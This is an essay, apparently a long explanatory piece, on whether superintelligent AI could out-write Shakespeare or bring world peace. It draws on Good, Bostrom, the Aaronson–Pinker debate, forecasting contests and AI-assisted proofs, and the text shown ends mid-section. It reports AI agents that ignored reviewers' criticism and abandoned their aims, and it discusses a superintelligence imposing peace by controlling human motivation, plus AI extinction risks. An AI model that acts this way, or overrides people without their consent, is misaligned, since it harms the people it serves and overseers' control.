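# Could advanced AI write better than Shakespeare or bring world peace?

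## What the claim says and what it depends on

A superintelligent AI system is one that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual field. People who expect such systems often explain the idea by suggesting that one would write better plays than Shakespeare and bring lasting peace, either by finding settlements that diplomats have missed or by eliminating the greed that people blame for wars. Sceptics reply that some of these feats may be beyond any intelligence, or that nobody could tell whether a machine had managed them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the psychologist Steven Pinker are among those who have debated the matter in public.

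The idea is decades older than the current technology. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He recognized the limits of the computers of his day and remarked that "man has the advantage in imagination" (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*), but his definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not exclude imagination.

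*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best human minds "in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. Most later writers follow this definition. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify because it was good only at chess. Bostrom also excludes corporations and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are too loosely integrated to count as one intellect, and in many fields they do worse than a single person.

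Part of the claim follows from either definition. Writing a play is an intellectual activity and negotiating a treaty takes social skill, so a superintelligence would outdo every living playwright and diplomat. But neither definition guarantees that a play much better than *Hamlet* is possible. If the best human work at some task is already close to the limit, nothing can far surpass it, and the task belongs among the exceptions Bostrom allows for with the word "practically". Bostrom makes a similar reservation about ethics, saying that a superintelligence would answer moral questions more accurately than people do "in so far as they have correct answers" that reasoning can reach. Literature seems to need the same proviso. Peace needs a different one, because it depends on other people as well as on the negotiator's skill.

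### Four questions

It helps to take the claim in pieces.

1. Does anything better than the best human work exist to be found? The distance between the best human performance on a task and the best performance possible is the task's *headroom*.
2. Could a machine produce it?
3. Could people recognise it?
4. Would they accept it, or act on it?

*Hamlet* runs to about 30,000 words, and the number of possible texts of that length, using a vocabulary of 20,000 words, has some 129,000 digits. Even if one of those texts is better than *Hamlet*, a machine still has to find it. No computer could try more than a vanishing fraction of them, so the machine needs some sense of which changes would improve a text. If it has that sense and writes the play, a theatre's script reader may receive it among ten thousand others that week, find it odd, as new work often is, and give up after a scene. Or critics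 may read it and agree that it is better, while audiences go on buying tickets for *Hamlet* because they want a play by somebody who lived and died.

Another example is a treaty between two states that are fighting over a province. Some division of land, money and guarantees would leave both better off than another year of war. (A later section covers the bargaining theory of war, which addresses why states fight when such a division exists.) An AI may fail to find the terms, because they depend on what each government would privately settle for, and both governments have reason to hide that. If it does find them, the governments have no equivalent of a mathematician's proof-checking program to confirm that the treaty is better than continuing to fight. Even if both governments are convinced, one prime minister may refuse to sign because the concession would bring down the coalition.

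An AI could arguably write a great play even if nobody staged it, but a peace treaty it drafted would not bring peace unless the parties signed it. A superintelligence might also be able to stop a war without anyone's agreement. Bostrom's list of technologies it would be likely to develop includes fine-grained control of human motivation and weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely. Either might work, though people who hope for world peace do not usually have such methods in mind.

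Arguments about the claim often shift from one question to another. In October 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). Cowen expected a model to match a median Pablo Neruda poem within a year. He thought models would reach 8.8 on a ten-point scale within a few years but perhaps never 10. Altman answered, "I think we will reach the 10, and you won't care." Cowen had doubted that a machine could write such a poem, but Altman's reply was mostly about whether anyone would value it. He said readers care that a person wrote the poem, much as chess players care about beating a human opponent and don't mind that computers play better.

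Developers often grade a model's writing against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Cowen was doubtful because he suspected that a truly great poem has something that no rubric covers. Altman replied that people who cannot write a 10 may still be able to tell when they are reading one, and that their verdicts could guide the training. Cowen agreed that this was possible, but said humanity might only reach such verdicts collectively, through a process that is "a little mysterious and history-laden". Recognition therefore matters during training as well as afterwards, because people's judgements cannot steer a machine towards a better poem if they cannot recognise it. Neither man discussed headroom, and their scale stops at Neruda's best.

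The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that people would find it hard to give a superintelligent AI sensible instructions, whether or not it wanted to obey them. For example, someone who cannot tell a better play from a merely strange one would have trouble telling the AI what to write.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so small doubts about each add up to a large doubt about the whole claim. Someone who gives each of the four steps an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, is giving the whole claim a chance of about 41 per cent.

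### Language models and how people test them

Most of the recent evidence on machine writing and machine mediation comes from language models. A language model is an AI system that developers train to predict text, and which can then write, converse and act on instructions. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any opening, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. To write, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. *There's No I in AI* (2026), a simplified account, starts from counts of characters in the first chapter of *Ulysses* (40,409 in some 7,000 words) to show how strong the statistical regularities of prose are. A modern model goes far beyond such counts, because its predictions can depend on many thousands of words of context. The same essay dismisses the apparent intelligence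 of ChatGPT as pareidolia, the tendency to see faces in clouds. That verdict matters little here, because a reader can judge a scene without a theory of what went on inside its writer.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. Developers start with a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and run it over an enormous collection of writing. At each point, the training program compares the network's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the numbers to make that token more probable. The penalty is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the right token, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one in two and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The resulting network can continue a legal brief or a page of blank verse, but it doesn't favor good verse over bad, because the penalty depends only on how well it predicted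 the next token.

Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. In one common method, people or other models compare pairs of answers to the same request, and developers train a second model to predict those choices by scoring each answer. Under the standard formula, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are their scores, so if A scores one point higher, about 73 per cent of raters should choose it. The developers then adjust the language model towards answers that score well. Some tasks, such as proofs, are checkable, meaning that a fixed procedure can test the result, and for these developers can skip the raters and reward success directly. Plays and peace treaties are not checkable, so training for them depends on somebody's judgement, and Cowen's worry about rubrics applies.

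Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a chosen set of texts, such as one author's books. It can work the same way as pretraining, with far less text, and it makes that author's vocabulary, sentence rhythms and subjects more probable in the model's output. Fine-tuning on Shakespeare's plays therefore rewards a model for sounding like Shakespeare, not for improving on him.

To judge the results, researchers often use a blind comparison, in which readers choose between texts without knowing who or what wrote them. This keeps readers' opinions of AI from affecting their choices. If readers have no preference overall, each text should win about half the time. With 100 independent choices, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so a 55 to 45 split is weak evidence of a preference and a 70 to 30 split is strong evidence. Even a clear result applies only to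 the readers and texts tested. Beating a masterpiece would be a much stronger result than beating a competent short story, but it is hard to test because educated readers would recognise a text like *Hamlet* and the comparison would no longer be blind. Researchers can run the same kind of test on a mediator's draft statement, but not on peace itself, which has to last for years among people who know how it came about.

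### Why the answer matters for risk

People have long used hopes this large as a reason to accept danger. Good's 1965 paper opens, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He also thought that such machines "could even make useful political and economic suggestions" (quoted on a Roanoke College page). People who repeat his definition often leave out his condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control.

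Bostrom made the argument more explicit in 2003. He wrote that it is "hard to think of any problem" that a superintelligence could not solve or at least help to solve, and named disease, poverty and environmental destruction. He also described dangers, including a machine that serves only its makers and one that pursues some arbitrary goal at everyone's expense. But he thought that people would probably build superintelligence sooner or later if it was feasible, so it mattered whether it came before or after other dangerous technologies. For illustration, if superintelligence and weapons based on advanced nanotechnology each carry a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, developing the weapons first exposes humanity to both risks, or 19 per cent in all. If superintelligence comes first and then removes the danger from the weapons, the total risk is only 10 per cent. Bostrom concluded that the safest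 course was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

The reduction in risk in that calculation depends on a superintelligence being able to stop people from using terrible weapons in war or terrorism, which is almost the same as the claim that it could bring world peace. If it could not stop them, the total risk would be 19 per cent in either order. The calculation also assumes that the risk from superintelligence is the same whether people build it early or late, which is doubtful if they would use the extra years to make it safer.

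More recently, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compared developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". This working paper considers only the interests of people who already exist, all of whom will otherwise age and die, and it finds that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". In many of its scenarios, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Its simplest model considers only life expectancy. Under the assumptions Bostrom chose, launching a superintelligence would raise life expectancy at any risk of catastrophe up to 97 per cent. This threshold depends on how much a successful superintelligence is assumed to extend people's lives. If people have R years left without superintelligence and would have L years with a successful one, launching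 raises the average whenever the risk is below 1 − R/L. A threshold of 97 per cent means that success multiplies the remaining years by about 33. If success only doubled them, the threshold would be 50 per cent.

Bostrom did not offer the 97 per cent as an acceptable risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opens with a note that it omits other important factors, and he said in a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong that he would not necessarily endorse its stance all things considered. The statistician Olle Häggström was unpersuaded. In *Full speed ahead*, he read the paper and a recent one by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei as a case for accelerating AI, and called that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

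Better plays add little to these calculations of AI's benefits and risks, in which most of the benefit comes from longer lives. They matter as a test of the assumption that a machine far ahead of people in some fields will be far ahead in all of them. If that assumption fails for work that no procedure can check, then anyone weighing the benefits against the risks has to argue for the benefits one field at a time.

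In "What Good is Superintelligent AI?", the philosopher Tanya de Villiers-Botha disputes the whole justification. The chapter appears in *Computers with Salaries and Cemeteries*, a Springer collection on AI ethics; Stellenbosch University's list of her publications dates it to 2025, while the bookseller jpc gives May 2026 for the hardback. She argues that the expected benefits are too uncertain to justify large risks now, such as worsening climate change to power AI in the hope that AI will later repair the climate. Progress over the past two years has weakened the part of her case that concerns how near superintelligence is. But faster progress does not address her other objection, that problems like climate change persist partly because many parties, each looking after its own short-term interest, would have to change their behaviour together. Altman's account of the benefits in Conversations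 with Tyler also leaves that coordination to people. He says OpenAI would put a cheap superintelligence in everybody's hands, and then "you all figure out how the world gets way better".

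## Is there room above the best human performance?

The human brain is unlikely to be at the upper limit of any intellectual ability. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (July 2022), Aaronson pointed out that it had to fit through a birth canal, be carried on two legs and run on the food a forager could find. He added that evolution did not optimise brains for algebraic number theory, or for anything else with no survival value at the time, and he saw no reason to think that they had come near the limits of what physics allows.

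The argument is stronger for theorems than for plays. Playwrights rely on telling stories, guessing at motives and winning people over. These abilities probably helped some of our ancestors leave more children, so evolution had a long time to improve them. Proving theorems gave no such advantage. The best human plays may therefore be harder to beat than the best human algebra, but that is no reason to think they are at the limit.

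### Geniuses at a thousand times the speed

A month earlier, in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson had tried to show that superintelligence is possible, without first defining the term. He imagined an AI that said whatever Albert Einstein would say but thought a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. In a year it would think whatever Einstein would have thought in a thousand years at his peak. Aaronson then added AI versions of John von Neumann, Srinivasa Ramanujan, Jane Austen and Pinker, all equally fast and able to work with thousands of copies of themselves. He argued that they would quickly become the main intellectual force on earth, and that this was enough to call them superintelligent.

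One way to build such an AI would be to simulate a brain neuron by neuron, which should work if thinking is a kind of computation. Aaronson did not expect anyone to do it that way. He chose real people to avoid assuming anything that might turn out to be impossible.

If Austen could work a thousand times faster, she would write more novels. She finished six before she died at 41, and the best of six thousand ought to be better than the best of six, if somebody can pick it out. But she wrote about people she had watched, and they would still live at normal speed. To her, a neighbour's week-long visit would seem to last nineteen years, and a friend who read a draft in ten hours would seem to take more than a year.

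Pinker made the same objection about science. More thinking can't speed up the data from particle accelerators and clinical trials, so he expected a thousandfold increase in scientists' speed to bring much less than a thousandfold increase in discovery. That seems right, but sometimes the data already exist. One commenter on the exchange, Mateus Araújo, estimated that physicists had the theoretical basis for special relativity by 1862, which was 43 years before Einstein published it.

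Pinker also argued that speed helps little when the number of possibilities grows exponentially. In a blind search for a better *Hamlet*, for example, each extra word multiplies the number of possible texts by the size of the vocabulary, 20,000, so a searcher working a thousand times faster could not cover texts even one word longer in the same time. Aaronson replied that this missed the point of the example, because the simulated Einstein had Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts as well as the extra speed. He was right about the example, but the returns to speed may still shrink. If each new theory takes ten times as much work as the last, working a thousand times faster produces only about three more theories in the same time.

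Ernest Davis, a computer scientist involved in the emails that led to the debate, suggested imagining a sped-up version of a mediocre physicist of 1910 who rejected both relativity and atoms. Davis expected thousands of mediocre papers and no breakthroughs. He thought a fast Einstein might well produce the papers of 1905 in a day, but that nobody could be confident about how much would follow. Aaronson considered it a radical view that Einstein would do little more with a thousand years and all of modern knowledge, and he seems to be right. Still, the example of a fast Einstein is a much stronger reason to expect more work of Einstein's or Austen's standard than to expect work far above it.

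### Superintelligence and superpowers

Pinker's deeper objection was that intelligence is not a quantity. He defined it as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, and concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. For example, a basketball strategy that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for one trying to lose. Even Einstein was not brilliant in many areas, and Pinker cited Einstein's plan for world peace as an example. If intelligence is a collection of mechanisms, each good for some purposes and useless for others, nobody can create a superintelligence by increasing a single quantity.

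Another commenter, Andrew Gauthier, answered that Pinker had confused a strategy with the player who thinks of it. A good player can work out a strategy under professional or college rules, and can also learn to drive and translate.

The writer Sarah Constantin asked why Pinker accepted *g*, the general factor that psychologists extract from intelligence tests, but not general intelligence in machines. He replied that *g* describes differences among people, much as a consumer magazine's overall rating describes differences among cars. Cars with better engines often have better sound systems too, but no one could learn from that how to build a supercar. He also compared "superintelligence" to "superpower". Anyone can imagine and recognise Superman, but no single physiology produces flight, X-ray vision and great strength. Engineers have built machines with each of these abilities, using a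 different technology for each.

Aaronson thought that Pinker was mixing up whether such a mind is a coherent idea with whether it is physically possible. He called an idea coherent if people would recognise the thing when they saw it. A perpetual motion machine is coherent, though physics presumably rules it out, while a square circle is not. If Pinker agreed that people could recognise a mind as far above von Neumann's as von Neumann's was above the average, then they disagreed only about whether physics allows one, and the limits on human brains suggest that it does. Aaronson also imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic asking why one device should play music, do sums and order food. The sceptic would have been right that each job was hard, but wrong to conclude that no machine would do them all.

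The superpower comparison does show that success at one task doesn't guarantee success at another. But the claim about Shakespeare and peace doesn't require intelligence to be a single ingredient. The plays and treaties would be just as good if one mechanism produced the plays and a quite different one produced the treaties.

Some of what Pinker expected in 2022 has turned out wrong. He wrote that nobody was using GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, to answer email or to write articles or legal briefs, except as a demonstration, because the program could not represent intentions. That explanation implied that the limit would last, but ChatGPT came out five months later, and people now use language models for all three. He also doubted that larger models would stop making the silly mistakes that critics had collected. Many of those mistakes have gone, although developers changed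 the training methods as well as the size. He was partly right about driving, where he wrote that machines appeared to be "years if not decades away" from surpassing people. Four years later, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes self-driving cars as safer than human drivers.

No existing system disproves his claim that there would be no all-powerful "wonder algorithm", but the claim seems less natural now that models trained mainly to predict text can prove theorems, write software and forecast elections.

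### What sets the limit

People reached perfect play in noughts and crosses long ago. Two careful players always draw, so a superintelligence could only draw against a careful ten-year-old. Chess presumably has perfect play too, but no human comes close to it, so programs had room to overtake the world champion. Mathematics has no upper limit, because there are always more theorems to prove.

In literature, the audience sets the limit. A machine could write a play with ten thousand characters whose speeches echo one another according to a rule too complicated for anybody to hear, but it would be wasted on people who can keep only so much in mind and sit for only a few hours. The best possible play is the one that does most for an audience with those limits, and nobody knows how far *Hamlet* falls short of it. Directors regularly cut the text, which suggests that it has some room for improvement,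 but people who talk about surpassing Shakespeare mean more than a well-cut *Hamlet*.

The best possible result for peace is a world without war, and the world is far from it. But a mediator controls only part of the result. Suppose ten peace talks fail, eight because one side would rather fight than accept anything the other could offer, and two because nobody thought of terms that both would have signed. A perfect mediator could have saved only the last two talks.

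In forecasting, chance sets the limit, and it is possible to calculate how much room is left. Researchers often grade a forecast with the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the event's true chance is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

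The first term on the right is the penalty that comes from the event's uncertainty, and it is the same for every forecaster. Only the second depends on the forecaster. If the true chance is 0.7, a perfect forecaster says 0.7 and expects a score of 0.21. One who says 0.5 about everything expects 0.25, and one who says 0.6 expects 0.22, which leaves only 0.01 to gain.

That calculation treats the true chance as fixed, but the chance depends on what the forecaster can find out. Suppose half of the events with a 70 per cent chance really have a 95 per cent chance and the other half have a 45 per cent chance. Someone who can tell the two kinds apart expects an average score of about 0.15, well below the 0.21 that seemed to be the best possible. Forecasters may have more room to improve by learning relevant facts than by reasoning better about the facts everybody already has. For some events, such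 as a coin toss next year, there is presumably nothing useful to learn.

### A near tie in forecasting

AI forecasters have caught up with the best human forecasters but have not overtaken them. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares ten of its professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the two teams were nearly level on the latest questions. On the site's scale, where zero is a tie, the bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94 per cent of the time. Individual professionals still took the top four places, but they held only six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

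Other comparisons have had similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI models probably now match people with exceptional forecasting records on the institute's ongoing test. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, withdrew his judgement of a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. On 20 August a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots.

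AI systems that match people may have reached a limit, or they may go on to do better. Some of the evidence suggests a limit. On certain questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price acts as a shared estimate of the probability. Anyone who copied the price would match it. By 11 August the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters, most of them AI systems. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 had done worse than the price they were given, and that none had beaten it after a correction for the number of tests. A bot called Cassi and the median of the superforecasters came closest to beating it.

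A market price combines the knowledge of many people with money at stake, so it is a harder standard to beat than the best individual forecaster. It may also be close to the limit of how accurate forecasts can be. But a price can leave out information that no trader has thought to look up, and a forecaster who read every local newspaper and shipping record might find a lot of it. The tie between professionals and bots is good evidence that people have lost their lead, but much weaker evidence that nothing could forecast far better than either.

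### Where AI has passed the human record

In mathematics, AI has surpassed the best human performance. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, recount how OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and hundreds of further results in October. Two more followed in November.

The first is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Primes thin out as numbers grow, and near a large number x about one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. One can estimate the number of primes up to n by pretending that each x has a probability of 1/ln x of being prime and adding up the probabilities. For n = 1,000,000 this gives about 78,627, while the true count is 78,498, an error of about 130. In the simple version given in *The stochastic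 parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), the hypothesis is that this error never grows much faster than the square root of n, the size one would expect from random variation.

An AI had proved a weaker result earlier in the autumn. The error comes from the points where a function that Riemann studied equals zero, called its zeros. The further certain zeros lie from a "critical line", the larger the error can be. The earlier result put them within 3/8 of the line, which limits the error to roughly n to the power 7/8. The full hypothesis puts them exactly on the line, which reduces the power to 1/2. For n = 10²⁴, that lowers the limit from around 10²¹ to around 10¹², leaving aside smaller factors.

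Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November. He had found it with Claude, the company's language model, and published it as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of an argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after four checks, none of which required anyone to understand the argument. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the statement in Mathlib, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

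The second result concerns two calculations on square grids of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with a and b in its top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids, both add up every product that takes one number from each row and each column, but the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. A 20-by-20 grid has about 2.4 billion billion such products. The minus signs allow a shortcut that finds its determinant in a few thousand steps. The best known methods for the permanent take around 2ⁿ steps for an n-by-n grid, or about a million when n is 20.

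In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof on 23 November, and Aaronson (2026) summarised them the next day in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The proofs concern algebraic circuits, which are recipes of additions and multiplications. Mathematicians call a recipe polynomial, and regard it as manageable, if its length grows like some fixed power n^c, which can also be written e^(c ln n). Anthropic's proof shows that the length of any recipe for the permanent must grow at least as fast as e raised to some constant times (ln n)^(4/3), which eventually overtakes every fixed power. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 instead of 4/3. Both results exclude number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0, because plus and minus are the same there and the permanent therefore equals the determinant.

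Valiant's conjecture is a simpler relative of the P versus NP problem, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. The AI's result went beyond what any human mathematician had achieved. It also supports one of Pinker's points, because it proves that no intelligence, including AI, will ever find a manageable recipe of this kind for the permanent of large grids.

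Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist who has long criticised claims about AI, objected in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that the AI had not done it alone. Alpöge guided it for months, and Marcus thought current models could not have managed without him. That matters for the second of the four questions, whether a machine could do the work by itself. It matters less for headroom, because either way the result was beyond what mathematicians had achieved in 167 years. OpenAI's October results also involved far less guidance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a *Quanta Magazine* report that most of them came from a single prompt.

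### Work that no program can check

Kapoor and colleagues see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. Proofs are verifiable, as are forecasts once the outcome is known, while plays and peace treaties are open-ended. If the gap is real and growing, AI's record in mathematics is weak evidence of whether it will outdo Shakespeare.

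Their main evidence is an experiment in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It gave the research questions of two unpublished papers to AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out long tasks. Each agent had six days, $3,000 worth of access to a leading model and further credit for running experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the results as they would a submission to a major conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers gave them overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6 and firmly rejected both. They gave 3 and 2 out of 4 for originality, and complained more about unclear writing and conclusions that did not follow from the evidence.

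In this experiment, the agents received useful criticism of their work but failed to act on it. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times. The reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that human reviewers made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and carrying on in the same direction. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Failing to act on criticism may be easier for developers to fix than being unable to tell good open-ended work from bad.

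The experiment has other limitations. It covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the text and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A further run on one of the papers, with a different model and different software, failed in much the same ways, but newer models have since replaced both models. Showing that the gap is growing would also require measurements from at least two dates, and this experiment provides only one. The large gains on verifiable tasks make a growing gap plausible, but the gap would close again if open-ended work later improved by the same amount.

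A program can check a proof's logic but not the quality of its exposition, so a single proof allows a comparison between the two. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years, and her husband, Aaronson (2026), published her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse*. She said the paper came with a Lean certificate and used a "completely new bizarre code" that she had not expected, but that it also cited irrelevant work, left much unexplained and was "impossible to read" without AI help. The mathematics was therefore beyond anything people had achieved, while the exposition was worse than what a competent graduate student would hand in.

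The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is similar. Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) repeated the computer checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors. He has also drafted a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. The guide's second version is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen unproved hypotheses. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof has to give people insight, so these results do not count. That seems too strict, since the theorem is true whether or not its proof gives anyone insight. But it would be a fair standard for a play, because a certificate that a tragedy is good cannot move an audience.

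The gap therefore looks real in late 2026, though there is little evidence about whether it is growing and none that it is permanent. In the 2022 debate, Aaronson gave "prove the Riemann hypothesis" and "create a blockbuster romantic comedy movie" as examples of goals that a future AI might pursue better than any human. Four years later, AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. There is no equivalent of Lean for checking whether a comedy is funny, so its makers have to wait for an audience's reaction.

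### Would a ceiling make AI less dangerous?

Fears about superintelligence may still be justified even if no machine can write a play much better than *Hamlet*. To do harm, an AI has to beat the people trying to stop it, and they may be far below the best possible performance. Joshua Zelinsky, another commenter on the debate, observed that a machine able to wipe out humanity with self-replicating devices would not need to write novels or understand politics. Nor would it need the lust for power that Pinker thought people wrongly attribute to machines. Aaronson noted that people have driven at least 900 animal species to extinction, mostly because the animals were in the way or because nobody cared enough to protect them.

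Even very little room for improvement can be decisive in a contest. In the forecasting example, the perfect forecaster's score was only 0.01 better than that of the one who said 0.6. Suppose the two bet against each other at odds that would be fair if the chance were 60 per cent, and the better forecaster stakes a quarter of their money each time. A win multiplies their total by about 1.17 and a loss by 0.75. After a hundred separate bets, with the expected seventy wins and thirty losses, the better forecaster has nearly nine times their starting money. An AI with a similarly small advantage in many markets or battles could gain a great deal, as long as its opponents kept competing.

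Many dangerous abilities are easy to test, so the gap between verifiable and open-ended work is not much comfort either. For example, it is easy to check whether a program has broken into a computer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, said that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything "you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him comparing the result to a private company producing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues is some evidence against the claim about improving AI, since their agents could do the engineering of AI research but could not choose or rescue a line of research. Such warnings have not persuaded Pinker. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*,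 Pinker (2026) accepts that the dangers of AI are real but argues that "doomerism", the belief that AI will probably destroy humanity, may be counterproductive.

A ceiling on performance protects defenders who can reach it. A careful ten-year-old can avoid losing at noughts and crosses against any opponent. Spies can get similar protection from the one-time pad, a cipher whose key is random, secret, as long as the message and never reused. No intelligence can work out the message from the coded text alone, because every message of that length is equally consistent with it. But in the 1940s Soviet clerks issued some pads twice, and American codebreakers, working largely by hand, read thousands of the messages.

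## How literary greatness is judged

Nobody can prove that one play is better than another the way a program can check a proof. People usually compare plays by one of three standards: the verdict of good critics, survival over generations, or the effect on an audience. A machine-written play might meet one standard and fail the others, so calling it better than *Hamlet* would mean little without saying by which standard.

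### Good critics and the test of time

*Of the Standard of Taste*, a 1757 essay by the Scottish philosopher David Hume, gives the best-known account of what makes a good critic. Hume began with two beliefs that seem to conflict. The first is that beauty is a feeling in the mind and not a quality of the object, which suggests that nobody's taste can be wrong. The second is that anyone who rated the minor poet John Ogilby as highly as Milton would seem as absurd as someone who thought a molehill as high as Tenerife.

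Hume argued that human minds are alike enough for certain qualities to please nearly all of them, but that most people are bad at noticing those qualities. A true judge needs five things. The first is delicacy, the ability to detect small ingredients in a mixture. In his example from *Don Quixote*, two men taste a barrel of wine. One finds it good apart from a hint of leather, and the other apart from a hint of iron. Everybody laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and a key on a leather thong is found at the bottom. The judge also needs practice, which includes rereading the same work, because showy writing can please at first and soon grow tiresome. The third requirement is comparison with admired works from other ages and nations, which teaches the judge how much praise to give. The judge must also be free from prejudice, setting aside any friendship or enmity towards the author, and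 have the good sense to follow how the parts of a long work fit together. Hume thought such people were rare, but he called their joint verdict "the true standard of taste and beauty".

Hume accepted that some differences in taste would remain and were nobody's fault. A reader's favourite author might be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and some people prefer comedy to tragedy. So his standard can't rank every pair of works. If good critics with a taste for comedy chose the machine's play and equally good critics with a taste for tragedy chose *Hamlet*, neither play would be better by that standard.

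David Hume, who set out rules for judging literature in "Of the Standard of Taste", was not a reliable judge himself. In that essay he called it absurd to rank Bunyan with Addison, but *The Pilgrim's Progress* now has far more readers than Addison's essays. He dedicated the book in which the essay first appeared to his friend John Home, whose tragedy *Douglas* had been a hit in Edinburgh, and credited Home with Shakespeare's genius without Shakespeare's "unhappy barbarism". Theatres rarely stage *Douglas* now. This early claim that a writer had improved on Shakespeare also broke Hume's own rule that critics should set aside friendship with an author.

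A more serious problem is that the account looks circular. *Not Circular* (Windsor, 2023) quotes the philosopher Peter Kivy's version of the objection, in which good works are those that good critics approve, good critics are those with the five qualities, and critics with the five qualities are those who approve good works. But people can check a critic's practice, fairness and good sense without first knowing which works are good. Delicacy is harder to check, because no physical evidence can show which critic was right about a play.

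Windsor replies that we can use the test of time to identify good works without asking any expert. Homer pleased people in Athens and Rome, and two thousand years later he pleased people in Paris and London, who had no reason to flatter him. Critics can draw general rules from works like his, use the rules to find out who notices small merits and faults, and trust those people to judge new work. Windsor imagines two visitors to the National Gallery who disagree about Caravaggio. One points out that a disciple's outstretched hand in *The Supper at Emmaus* is too big for its distance from the viewer. If the other accepts that painters of the period aimed at natural proportions, that visitor has to admit missing a fault. Enough of these episodes would provide decent evidence of which visitor is more perceptive.

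This avoids the circularity, but it relies almost entirely on survival. Windsor admits that Caravaggio himself was out of favour from the mid-seventeenth century until the early twentieth, so anyone who had applied the test of time in 1850 would have misjudged him. Critics, teachers and publishers also help decide what the next generation gets to read. Windsor answers that their opinions carry no special weight, because masterpieces are the works on which everybody agrees. This answer seems optimistic, because much of that agreement comes from what people are taught at school.

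### Shakespeare's reputation

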